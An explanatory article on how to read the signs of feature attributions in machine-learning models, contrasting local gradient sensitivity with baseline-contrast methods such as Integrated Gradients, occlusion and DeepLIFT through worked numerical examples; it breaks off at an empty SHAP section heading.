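# What positive and negative feature attributions mean: local sensitivity versus contrast with a baseline

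## What a feature attribution is, and the two questions it can answer

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the predictions of a machine-learning model. Each technique gives every input a number that represents its part in a single prediction. Users generally read a positive number as evidence for the output, a negative number as evidence against it, and the size as the strength of that evidence. Researchers developed most of these techniques for deep neural networks, whose workings nobody can read off from their parameters. The techniques apply equally well to a formula with two terms, which is enough to show that people use the word "attribution" for two different quantities.

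### The model, the score and the features

For this purpose, a model is a function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a result. The numbers are the features, such as the income, debts and age of a loan applicant, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph.

Attribution methods explain one number at a time, so someone must first choose which number to explain. A classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories computes one raw value per category, and a final step called the softmax converts these values into probabilities that add up to one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the quantity to explain, the score f(x), to be the raw value for one chosen category before the softmax.

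Attributions depend on which output is being explained. The softmax ties the classes together, so the probability of "cat" can rise because the raw value for "dog" fell, even if the raw value for "cat" didn't change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the output as a number between 0 and 1, which suits a probability, so attributions from two papers may not be on the same scale. Attributions also depend on the class, since a long ear may count for "rabbit" and against "cat" in the same photograph. Some models also return different kinds of numbers. An object detector, for example, gives a class score for each object it finds and the coordinates of a box around it. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, object to methods that merge the explanations of all these outputs into one picture. They argue that merging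 changes how the picture looks, but that a true explanation still belongs to one specific output.

Given a model and an input with d features, an attribution method returns an attribution vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), with one number per feature. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) formally define a feature attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to d numbers. Under this definition, the numbers can be slopes, shares of a total or arbitrary values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are infinitely many solutions, because there are d unknown numbers and only one prediction to constrain them. Whoever designs a method must therefore first decide what its numbers should measure.

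### How people read the sign

People usually interpret the sign without considering that decision. Captum's developers tell users of their open-source library of attribution methods that a positive score means the input contributed positively to the prediction, and a negative score means it contributed negatively. The magnitude gives the strength of the contribution, and zero means no contribution. They state this rule after an example with Integrated Gradients, a method that compares the input with a reference. The library also offers plain gradients, which use no reference, and "contributed" describes those much less well.

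Many writers call positive attributions supporting evidence and negative ones contradicting evidence. For images, researchers arrange the attributions in the shape of the picture and colour them to make an attribution map, or heatmap. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, in which red marks features that contribute to the score and blue marks features that suppress it. The blue areas are useful. In a test on a handwritten digit, Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one after another, starting with those with the lowest attributions, and the score went up.

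The early saliency maps have no sign because they show the absolute value of each slope. Ancona and colleagues left them out of their comparison because the absolute value hides the difference between positive and negative evidence. A bright patch on a saliency map marks pixels to which the score is sensitive, but it doesn't show whether increasing their values would raise or lower the score, so the patch alone isn't evidence for the class.

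### Slope and baseline

The slope of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. If raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03, the slope is about 3. A negative slope means that the score falls as the feature increases. This slope is called the partial derivative, ∂f/∂x₁, and is defined by letting the change in x₁ shrink towards zero. The list of all d slopes at one input is the gradient. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, but the slope of a curve can change from point to point, which is why Wang and colleagues describe gradients as the response of a prediction to infinitesimal changes in the input. Gradients also take little computation, since one backward pass through a neural network gives all the slopes together.

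Calculating a slope requires only the model and the input. Saying how much a feature contributed to the score also requires a baseline, because a contribution is a difference between two values. Cui and Fan compare this to the speed of a car, which is meaningless until we choose what counts as standing still. In ordinary talk, we measure speed relative to the road without saying so. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the observation that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

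The baseline is the input that represents this absence. A common choice is an all-black image for image models, and a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words for text models. Sarpong and Commey list several others, including the average of the data, a set of training examples, and a blurred copy of the image.

A baseline of zeros need not produce a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the score is close to zero, and they report that the black image meets this condition for image models. Cui and Fan fed a black image to an object detector and still got boxes and class scores out of it. It is safer, then, to compare the score at the input with the score at the baseline x′, whatever the second one turns out to be. An attribution method has the property of completeness if its numbers add up to exactly that difference:

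φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Sarpong and Commey regard this equation as the nearest thing the field has to a common target. Slopes do not in general satisfy it.

### Two investments

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model small enough to work out by hand. It predicts a person's total capital in ten years, C, from the amounts in two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The slopes are the two coefficients, 1.05 and 10. An extra dollar in the first investment adds $1.05 to the final capital, and an extra dollar in the second adds $10, so someone with a dollar to invest should choose the second. Because the model is linear, this is true however much money is already in either investment.

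Now suppose that the person put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, and one may want to know where it came from. With a baseline of nothing invested, the first investment accounts for 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second for 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second contribution. This is a slip, since the stated total of 115,000 requires 10,000.)

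| Question | Quantity | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should the next dollar go? | Slope | 1.05 | 10 |
| What produced this total? | Contribution, from a baseline of zero | 105,000 | 10,000 |

The slopes and the contributions rank the investments in opposite orders. An adviser who used the slopes to explain the $115,000 would give most of the credit to an investment that produced less than a tenth of it. Using the contributions to decide where to put new money would also be a mistake, because the adviser would choose the investment with the lower return.

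The two rows also have different units. A slope is in dollars of final capital per dollar invested, and a contribution is in dollars. If we record the first investment in thousands of dollars, its slope becomes 1,050, far above the slope of the second, although the investments themselves haven't changed. Its contribution is still $105,000. A change of unit like this one doesn't affect the sign of a slope, but it can change the slope's rank among the others, which is a problem in models that mix ages, incomes and numbers of late payments.

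Ancona and colleagues call coefficient times amount the most natural answer to the second question. Taimeskhanov and Garreau strengthen the case by showing that, for a linear model with a fixed baseline, no other attribution meets three requirements. The attributions must satisfy completeness, they must be zero for any feature that has no effect on the model's output, and they must be linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions.

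In the investment example, C is the sum of two smaller models, 1.05·x₁ and 10·x₂. The first does not depend on x₂, so x₂ gets zero there, and completeness requires x₁ to receive the whole difference, 1.05·(x₁ − x₁′). By the same reasoning, x₂ receives 10·(x₂ − x₂′) in the second. Linearity lets us add the two results, which gives 105,000 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₂ when both baseline amounts are zero. The slopes add up to 11.05 and so fail completeness, but someone deciding where to put the next dollar does not need the numbers to sum to the total.

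Both quantities are in common use. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners debug linear models by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values, and they treat the gradient as a deep network's counterpart of the coefficients. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists the two as separate methods. Saliency returns the gradient, while Input X Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature values, because in a linear model this product is the feature's total contribution.

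A software update can switch a plot from one quantity to the other with only a one-line note in the change log. An update to lime, an R package that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, changed the package's plots for regression models to show each feature's weight multiplied by its value, except for features that the package first sorts into ranges. For the investment model, this would change the bars from roughly 1.05 and 10 to roughly 105,000 and 10,000. A user who updated the package without reading the notes would find that the other feature now had the longer bar.

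Each feature in the investment model acts on its own, but Sarpong and Commey give an example in which the features interact: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. The method averages the score's slope with respect to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. Here each slope rises from 0 to 1, so its average is ½, and each feature changes by 1. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the first feature equals its baseline value and receives 0, while the second receives the full 1. Sarpong and Commey hold that both answers are valid, each for its own comparison. An attribution of ½ reported without its baseline therefore leaves out which comparison it describes. The slopes at (1, 1) are both 1. They involve no comparison with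 a baseline, and they sum to twice the score.

### Support and contradiction under each kind of method

In the investment example, both quantities are positive for both investments, so the disagreement is only about rank. The meaning of an attribution's sign also depends on the kind of method. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, a paper on testing attribution methods, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) define support and contradiction separately for local and baseline-oriented methods. For local methods, a positive attribution (support) means that a small increase in the feature should raise the score, and a negative one (contradiction) means that a small increase should lower it. For baseline-oriented methods, a positive attribution means that the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value raises the score relative to the baseline, and a negative one means that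 this difference lowers it.

For the second investment, a positive local attribution means that investing slightly more would increase the final capital, while a positive baseline-oriented attribution means that investing $1,000 instead of nothing increased it. Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two kinds "local" and "global" attribution. Iselborn and colleagues consider these names misleading because both kinds of method explain a single prediction.

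## The local reading: the sign as a direction of change

Local attributions describe what happens to the score when the input changes slightly. Suppose we change each feature xᵢ by a small amount δᵢ. If g₁, …, g_d are the slopes at x, the new score is approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. It replaces the score's curved surface with a flat one that touches it at x, and the error shrinks faster than the change in the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers. They began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. They then treated a deep network's slopes at a given image as the weights of a linear model that approximates the network only near that image.

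The sign of a single attribution describes how the score responds when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If feature i changes by δᵢ, the score changes by about gᵢδᵢ, which gives the local meanings of support and contradiction defined earlier. A small decrease in the feature therefore lowers the score if gᵢ is positive and raises it if gᵢ is negative. The negative case is easy to get wrong. Iselborn and colleagues define it correctly at the start of their paper, but later write that a negative value means that decreasing the feature reduces the score, which is what a positive value means.

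The one-feature model f(x) = 4x − x² has a score of 3 and a slope of −2 at x = 3. The linear approximation there predicts 2.8 at x = 3.1 and 3.2 at x = 2.9, close to the true values of 2.79 and 3.19. A second model, h(x) = 9 − 2x, has the same score and slope at x = 3, so it gets the same local attribution. But moving x from 0 to 3 raises the first model's score from 0 to 3 and lowers the second's from 9 to 3. The negative slope therefore doesn't determine whether the feature's present value raised or lowered the score relative to x = 0.

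As in the investment example, the size of a slope depends on the feature's unit. Iselborn and colleagues standardise their data. For a table of credit records, this means rescaling each column so that one unit is one standard deviation. The slopes are then easier to compare, but a "unit increase" in a feature means an increase of one standard deviation rather than a year or a dollar.

### How far a slope reaches

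The approximation holds for small changes, and how small depends on the model. Image classifiers typically contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions and the score is linear within each one. The approximation therefore has no error until a change crosses the border of a region, where the slope can change abruptly.

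*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single unit, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 above it (saturation). At x = 0.9 the slope is 1, and an increase of 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, but any further increase adds nothing. At exactly x = 1 there is no single slope, because a decrease lowers the score and an increase leaves it unchanged. Software still returns a number. Under the rule that Simonyan and colleagues use, a ReLU passes the gradient back only if its input was above zero. At x = 1 the ReLU's input, 1 − x, is exactly zero, so the attribution is 0, even though a small decrease in x would lower the score.

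A kink can also reverse the sign. The function v(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) is the distance between x and 1, and its graph is a V. At x = 0.99 the slope is −1, so increasing x lowers the score, but only for the first 0.01. An increase of more than 0.02 leaves the score higher than at the start. At the bottom of the V, any change raises the score, and the software rule again returns a slope of 0.

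Large networks can have many such borders close together. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) made a copy of one image with noise too faint for a person to see. They moved gradually from the original to the copy and tracked the slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The slopes changed considerably, even relative to the largest slope in the whole image, while the network kept classifying the image correctly. This example covers only one pixel and doesn't show how common the problem is, but there is reason to expect it elsewhere, because training rewards correct classification and nothing in the usual procedure keeps the slopes steady.

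### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues argue that the average slope in a neighbourhood is more meaningful than the slope at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the resulting maps by eye, since nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

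Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad, with signs kept, is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the original model's average score over the noisy copies of x. A positive value therefore means that a small increase in the feature raises this average, though it may not raise the original score. On the V-shaped function at x = 0.99, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 54% of the copies land on the left side, where the slope is −1, and 46% on the right, where it is +1. SmoothGrad therefore gives about −0.08, where the original gradient is −1. If most of the copies fell on the other side of a kink, the sign would change.

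Some versions take the absolute value of each slope before averaging. Sarpong and Commey point out that the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. On the V, the average is 1 because the slopes of −1 and 1 both become 1 and no longer cancel.

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but calculates the variance of the slopes. A variance is never negative, so VarGrad can't distinguish support from contradiction. A high value means that the feature's slope varies a lot near the input. In a linear model, every copy has the same slopes, so VarGrad is zero for every feature, however strongly the feature affects the score.

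Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, proved a general version of this for smooth scores. They expanded VarGrad and SmoothGrad into series involving higher-order derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. VarGrad's series contains no gradient term, while SmoothGrad's is the plain gradient plus higher-order terms. Expanding the gradient of the smoothed model around x produces the same series as SmoothGrad, so the higher-order terms are the effect of the smoothing. The result is therefore consistent with Sarpong and Commey, although Seo and colleagues conclude from it that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient.

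### When the sign depends on the perturbation

If averaging can change a sign, so can the choice of how widely to average. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) studies this choice with tools from signal processing, treating the score as a sum of waves in the value of each pixel. A wave's frequency is how rapidly the score rises and falls as that one pixel gets brighter or darker, not a measure of patterns across the picture. Calculating a slope multiplies each wave by its frequency, which amplifies the rapid waves, while averaging over perturbed inputs damps them. Together, these effects let through a band of frequencies that depends on the size of the perturbation.

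One of their propositions is that the perturbation level affects the sign of the gradient in Integrated Gradients. They prove it for a version without the final multiplication by the difference between input and baseline, which leaves the average slope along a path. The perturbation level is the fraction of the path, starting from the input, over which they average the slope. They consider one pixel whose contribution is a single symmetrical wave and show that the average slope can be positive or negative depending on that fraction.

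The model f(x) = 4x − x² shows the effect without any waves. With one feature, the average slope over a stretch is the difference in score between its two ends divided by its length. Start at x = 3, with a baseline of 0:

| Stretch | Share of the path | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| At 3 only | 0 | −2 |
| From 2 to 3 | one third | −1 |
| From 1 to 3 | two thirds | 0 |
| From 0 to 3 | all of it | 1 |

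Mehrpanah and colleagues infer that a positive or negative sign doesn't necessarily reflect a contribution of the same sign. That is correct if "contribution" means a fixed property of the pixel, as in their proof, which assumes the pixel's contribution is positive at every frequency. Each slope in the table is still correct for its own stretch, but reporting its sign without the stretch would be a mistake.

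The general theory also assumes that the network responds linearly to the distribution of perturbed inputs, which Mehrpanah and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. They tie its validity to perturbations that stay close to the input, but a path to a black image goes far from it. The one-feature example doesn't need this assumption, so sign changes are certainly possible, but it is less clear how often they occur in practice. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the paper's images mark in red the pixels whose attribution changed sign with the perturbation level, for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, but the paper doesn't count them.

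Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to square the slopes before averaging. Squares can't cancel, so combining several perturbation levels doesn't erase a feature whose sign differs between them. A signed average that changes from negative to positive across levels also passes through zero, as in the third row of the table, and at that level an influential feature would rank last. If the noise is symmetrical around an input at the bottom of the V, the slopes on the two sides also average to 0, while their squares average to 1.

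Squaring also did better in their experiments. In one test they inserted pixels into an image in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's score rose. With a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, squaring improved the result from 0.230 to 0.375 for SmoothGrad and from 0.227 to 0.401 for Integrated Gradients without the multiplication. But squaring moves features with large negative slopes from the bottom of the ranking to the top, alongside those with large positive slopes, so the test rewards finding influential pixels in either direction. It doesn't measure whether the sign correctly predicts the effect of a small change, and a squared slope doesn't show which way to move a feature.

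### Maps without signs

The unsigned saliency maps come from Simonyan and colleagues, who gave each pixel the largest absolute slope among its three colour channels. They wanted to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected these to lie on the object. They then used the maps to locate objects in photographs, a task for which the direction of the slope is irrelevant. In a 2013 competition, their method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained only on image labels, not on marked object positions.

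Smilkov and colleagues add that the sign of a slope can depend on the scene. For a classifier that recognises balls, brightening the pixels of a white ball on a dark background increases the contrast and gives positive slopes, whereas brightening a dark ball on a bright background reduces the contrast and gives negative ones. Both sets of pixels are evidence of a ball in the ordinary sense, but a red and blue map would show one ball as support and the other as contradiction. This doesn't happen with handwritten digits that are always white on black, and the researchers treat positive slopes in those images as a positive signal for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures from the slopes' absolute values.

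Discarding the sign also discards information about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, found that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, which would make the explanations nearly useless. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) that the similarity was partly due to taking absolute values. They compared attributions from a trained digit classifier with attributions from the same network after randomising its weights. The rank correlation was close to 1 with absolute values but fell to 0 when the signs were kept. The high correlation arose partly because about 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black and get zero attribution from both networks. When the signs were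 kept, the attributions for parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights became random.

This result concerns Integrated Gradients on one simple dataset, and Sundararajan and Taly don't claim it shows that the method is trustworthy. A longer paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), responded to the objections. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, plain gradients passed that paper's tests and Guided Backpropagation failed them.

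Guided Backpropagation discards signs at a different stage, as it works back from the score to the input. It deletes any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU, as well as signals at units that were switched off. Wang and colleagues consider its inability to identify negative influence a clear drawback. For example, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) has slope 2 − 3 = −1 at x = 1. Guided Backpropagation deletes the negative signal to the second unit and returns +2, which wrongly suggests that increasing x raises the score. The result can still contain negative numbers, because the first layer's weights may be negative, but neither sign reliably indicates the direction of change.

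On the V-shaped function at x = 0.99, with the same noise as before, the variants give:

| Variant | Value | Meaning of the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | Direction of the score for a very small increase |
| SmoothGrad, signs kept | −0.08 | Direction of the average score over noisy copies |
| Absolute value, or average of absolute values | 1 | None |
| Average of squares | 1 | None |
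| VarGrad | 0.99 | None |
| Guided Backpropagation | −1 | Unreliable, though correct here |

### What counts as an increase

Even a correct sign is useful only if the reader knows what it means to increase the feature. For an income this is obvious. *Saliency Maps* gives the corresponding reading for an image: if the colour values of a pixel increased, the predicted probability of the class would go up for a positive gradient and down for a negative one. (If the gradient is that of the raw score, the reading applies to the raw score and not necessarily to the probability.)

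A grey pixel has one value, and increasing it usually makes the pixel brighter. If the file format stores black as the highest value, increasing it makes the pixel darker, so the slope has the opposite sign. A colour pixel has three values, so "brighter" is a change in three features at once. With slopes of 3 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue, raising all three equally raises the score, since the slopes add up to 1, but raising green alone lowers it. The sign for the whole pixel therefore depends on the chosen direction of change. A fully white pixel can only get darker, so its slopes are useful only for predicting how darkening it would affect the score.

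The sign is harder to interpret for words. A language model represents each word by an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the gradient contains a slope for each of them. Increasing the seventeenth number in the embedding of "fine" doesn't turn it into another word. The sign of that slope is also arbitrary, because flipping the sign of the seventeenth number for every word, and of the weights that multiply it, gives a model with identical predictions and the opposite slope. The length of the gradient vector doesn't depend on these signs and measures how sensitive the score is to the word, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a change would raise or lower the score.

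The approximation gives a meaningful sign once we name a replacement. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, "fine" is (1, 2), and the slopes are 3 and −1. Replacing "fine" with "good" at (2, 4) changes the embedding by (1, 2), so the predicted change in score is 3·1 − 1·2 = 1. Replacing it with "poor" at (0, 3) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the predicted change is −4. The gradient is the same in both cases, so the sign depends on the replacement as well as on "fine". Swapping words is also a large step, so it is safer to run the model on the new sentence. Multiplying the slopes by the embedding itself produces one signed number per word, but that number is a contrast with a baseline, a vector of zeros.

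A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount. If a loan model records home ownership as 0 or 1, the slope at 0 describes the effect of a slight increase, such as to 0.01, which no applicant can have. The training data contain only 0s and 1s, so they don't determine how the score behaves between those values. If the score were 3x² − 2x, where x is home ownership, the slope at 0 would be −2, but changing x from 0 to 1 would raise the score from 0 to 1. For an applicant who already owns a home, x can't increase at all. Running the model twice, once with each answer, and comparing the scores avoids the problem.

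Categories with more than two values usually become several yes/no features, exactly one of which is 1. Suppose an applicant lives in the south, and the slopes are 5 for "south" and 2 for "north". Moving north changes "north" from 0 to 1 and "south" from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is 2 − 5 = −3, even though the slope for "north" is positive.

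## The baseline-oriented reading: the sign as a contrast

In a baseline-oriented attribution, the sign shows whether a feature's difference from its baseline value raised or lowered the score relative to the baseline's score. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a paper on explaining weather models, applies this reading to forecasts, where features with positive attributions push the forecast above the output for the baseline and features with negative attributions push it below.

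Suppose a lender compares an applicant who owes $5,000 with a baseline applicant who owes $20,000. If owing less raises the score, debt receives a positive attribution. The sign describes the effect of owing $15,000 less, so it doesn't mean that debt in general helps an applicant.

As in the investment example, these attributions have the same unit as the score. The feature's own unit cancels, because a change of unit that shrinks the difference from the baseline increases the slope by the same factor. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) requires that converting a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leave its attribution unchanged. The same cancellation applies to words. Flipping the sign of one number in every embedding reverses both that number's difference from zero and its slope, so the attribution stays the same.

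The sizes of the attributions depend on which score is explained. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a model that adds two features and converts the sum to a probability, which is 0.5 when both features are at their baseline of zero. With x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost 1 and the first feature gets an attribution of 0.5. With both features at 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each feature gets 0.25. The first feature's attribution has halved although its value has doubled. They therefore prefer to explain the sum rather than the probability.

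Many of these methods multiply by the feature's difference from its baseline value, so a feature that equals its baseline value receives zero. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical models, uses this fact to prove that if the baseline differs from the patient's data only in the features responsible for the prediction, those features receive all the attribution. But a zero may only mean that the feature has the same value in the input and the baseline. Black pixels in an image of a digit get zero against a black baseline even if the classifier relies on them to tell a 3 from an 8.

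### Saturation

Researchers developed these methods partly because the gradient can be zero for a feature that produced the whole score. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the saturating model from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, but the slope at the input is 0.

That slope is correct for small changes, since moving x to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the score at 1. But it doesn't explain why the score is 1 instead of 0, because x is the model's only feature and must account for the whole rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call the general requirement sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. They point out that methods like LIME, which fit a simple model to samples near the input, may not meet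 this requirement because they may explore only the flat region.

It is less clear how often saturation causes trouble in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used attributions to choose which pixels to erase, up to 157 (a fifth of the image), to make one digit look like another. Integrated Gradients, which uses slopes all the way from the baseline to the input, did about as well as multiplying the input by its gradient, which uses only the slopes at the input. They infer that saturation isn't common on this dataset.

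### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input. For the saturating model, the calculation is:

1. Choose a baseline. Here x′ = 0, where the score is 0.
2. Draw a straight path from the baseline to the input. Its points are x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. Here they are 2α.
3. Average the slope along the path. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is ½.
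4. Multiply the average by the feature's difference from the baseline. Here this gives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole rise in the score.

With several features, all of them move along the path together, each at its own constant rate. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where the integral is the average slope. Software approximates it from a finite number of points. In the version that Sundararajan and colleagues published, the points divide the path into m equal steps, and the calculation uses the slope at the end of each step. For the saturating model this gives 0.5 with 4 steps, 0.9 with 20 and 0.98 with 100, if the slope at the kink counts as 0.

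Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Smoother models can need far fewer. *GNN-VIEW* reports that 4 steps recovered 99.42% of the shift in predicted temperature in a test on a forecast of Hurricane Laura, but that the accuracy of 4 steps varies significantly.

Captum's tutorial page *Integrated Gradients* has an example with attributions of both signs. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. It is flat on the first half of the path between them, and on the second half its slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The slopes therefore average ½ and −½ over the whole path. Multiplying these averages by the differences between input and baseline, 3 and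 1, gives attributions of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

The −0.5 means that x₂ being 1 instead of 0 lowered the score. It is x₂'s share of a change in which both features changed together, so it can differ from the effect of changing x₂ alone. Setting only x₂ back to 0 would raise the score from 1 to 2, an increase of 1 rather than 0.5.

The same reading applies to images. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The edges of lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones. The pixels inside the lesions therefore lowered the score for the predicted grade compared with black, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the lesions' boundaries.

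### Why the attributions add up

Completeness, the property that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), follows from two facts of calculus. Let F(α) be the score at the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the path. As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so the chain rule gives the rate of change of the score, as written out in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026):

F′(α) = (x₁ − x₁′) · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + (x_d − x_d′) · ∂f/∂x_d

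We then integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes F(1) − F(0) = f(x) − f(x′). On the right, each term becomes the attribution of one feature. The proof works only if every part of the path counts equally. Versions that weight some parts more than others generally lose completeness.

Sensitivity follows because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, all the other features have zero attribution, so the one that differs must receive the whole difference in score.

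Completeness also gives the size of an attribution a definite meaning. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain that with completeness, a value of 2 means the feature contributed 2 to the change in score, whereas methods without it need some other principle to fix their scale. Completeness also provides the total needed to express attributions as percentages. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs −3%.

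Completeness alone doesn't determine the individual values, because giving the whole difference to the first feature and nothing to the others would also satisfy it. The Integrated Gradients formula can also fail when the path runs exactly along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that it is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns numbers, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If ReLU has slope 0 at zero, writing the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 0 and 1, while writing it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives them 1 and 0.

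### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and measures how far the score falls. In the version that Ancona and colleagues study, removing a feature means setting it to zero:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

A positive value means the score is higher with the feature than without it. For the saturating model at x = 2, occlusion gives 1 − 0 = 1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

When a model has several features, occlusion removes one at a time and leaves the others unchanged, which can hide a feature's contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues extend the saturating model to two features, s(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), whose score reaches 1 once the features add up to 1. At (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the score at 1 because the other is enough to keep it there. Occlusion therefore attributes 0 to both features, although removing both would lower the score to 0. Integrated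 Gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, attributes ½ to each.

Occlusion can also overcount. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the score by 1, so the attributions are 1 and 1, but the score is only 1 above the baseline. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, attribute this to occlusion leaving out interactions. The separate removals change the score by −2 in total, while removing both features together changes it by −1. The difference of +1 is the interaction between the features, which can't be measured by removing only one of them.

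Researchers often occlude a patch of an image instead of a single pixel, and the resulting attributions depend on the patch's size. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of different sizes, and the attributions were concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records how much the output of every internal unit differs between the two. It then works back from the score, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed into it. At a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times its difference. At a ReLU or similar unit, the basic rule, Rescale, replaces the slope with the difference in the unit's output divided by the difference in its input.

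In the two-feature saturating model, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the baseline to −1 at (1, 1), and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ordinary slope at −1 is 0, but the ratio of output change to input change is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = ½. Each feature therefore receives ½, and the contributions add up to the score difference of 1. The calculation takes only one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients takes one for each step along the path.

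Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. For example, the function in Captum's tutorial can also be written as ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1), DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the tutorial's version and 2 and −1 for this one. The signs agree, but the sizes depend on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions because it uses only the slopes of the function as a whole.

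DeepLIFT also has trouble with networks that multiply internal values together, such as some networks for text. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂), where their formulation of DeepLIFT loses completeness. At (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the score is 2, but the attributions are 2 and 2, which sum to 4.

### SHAP

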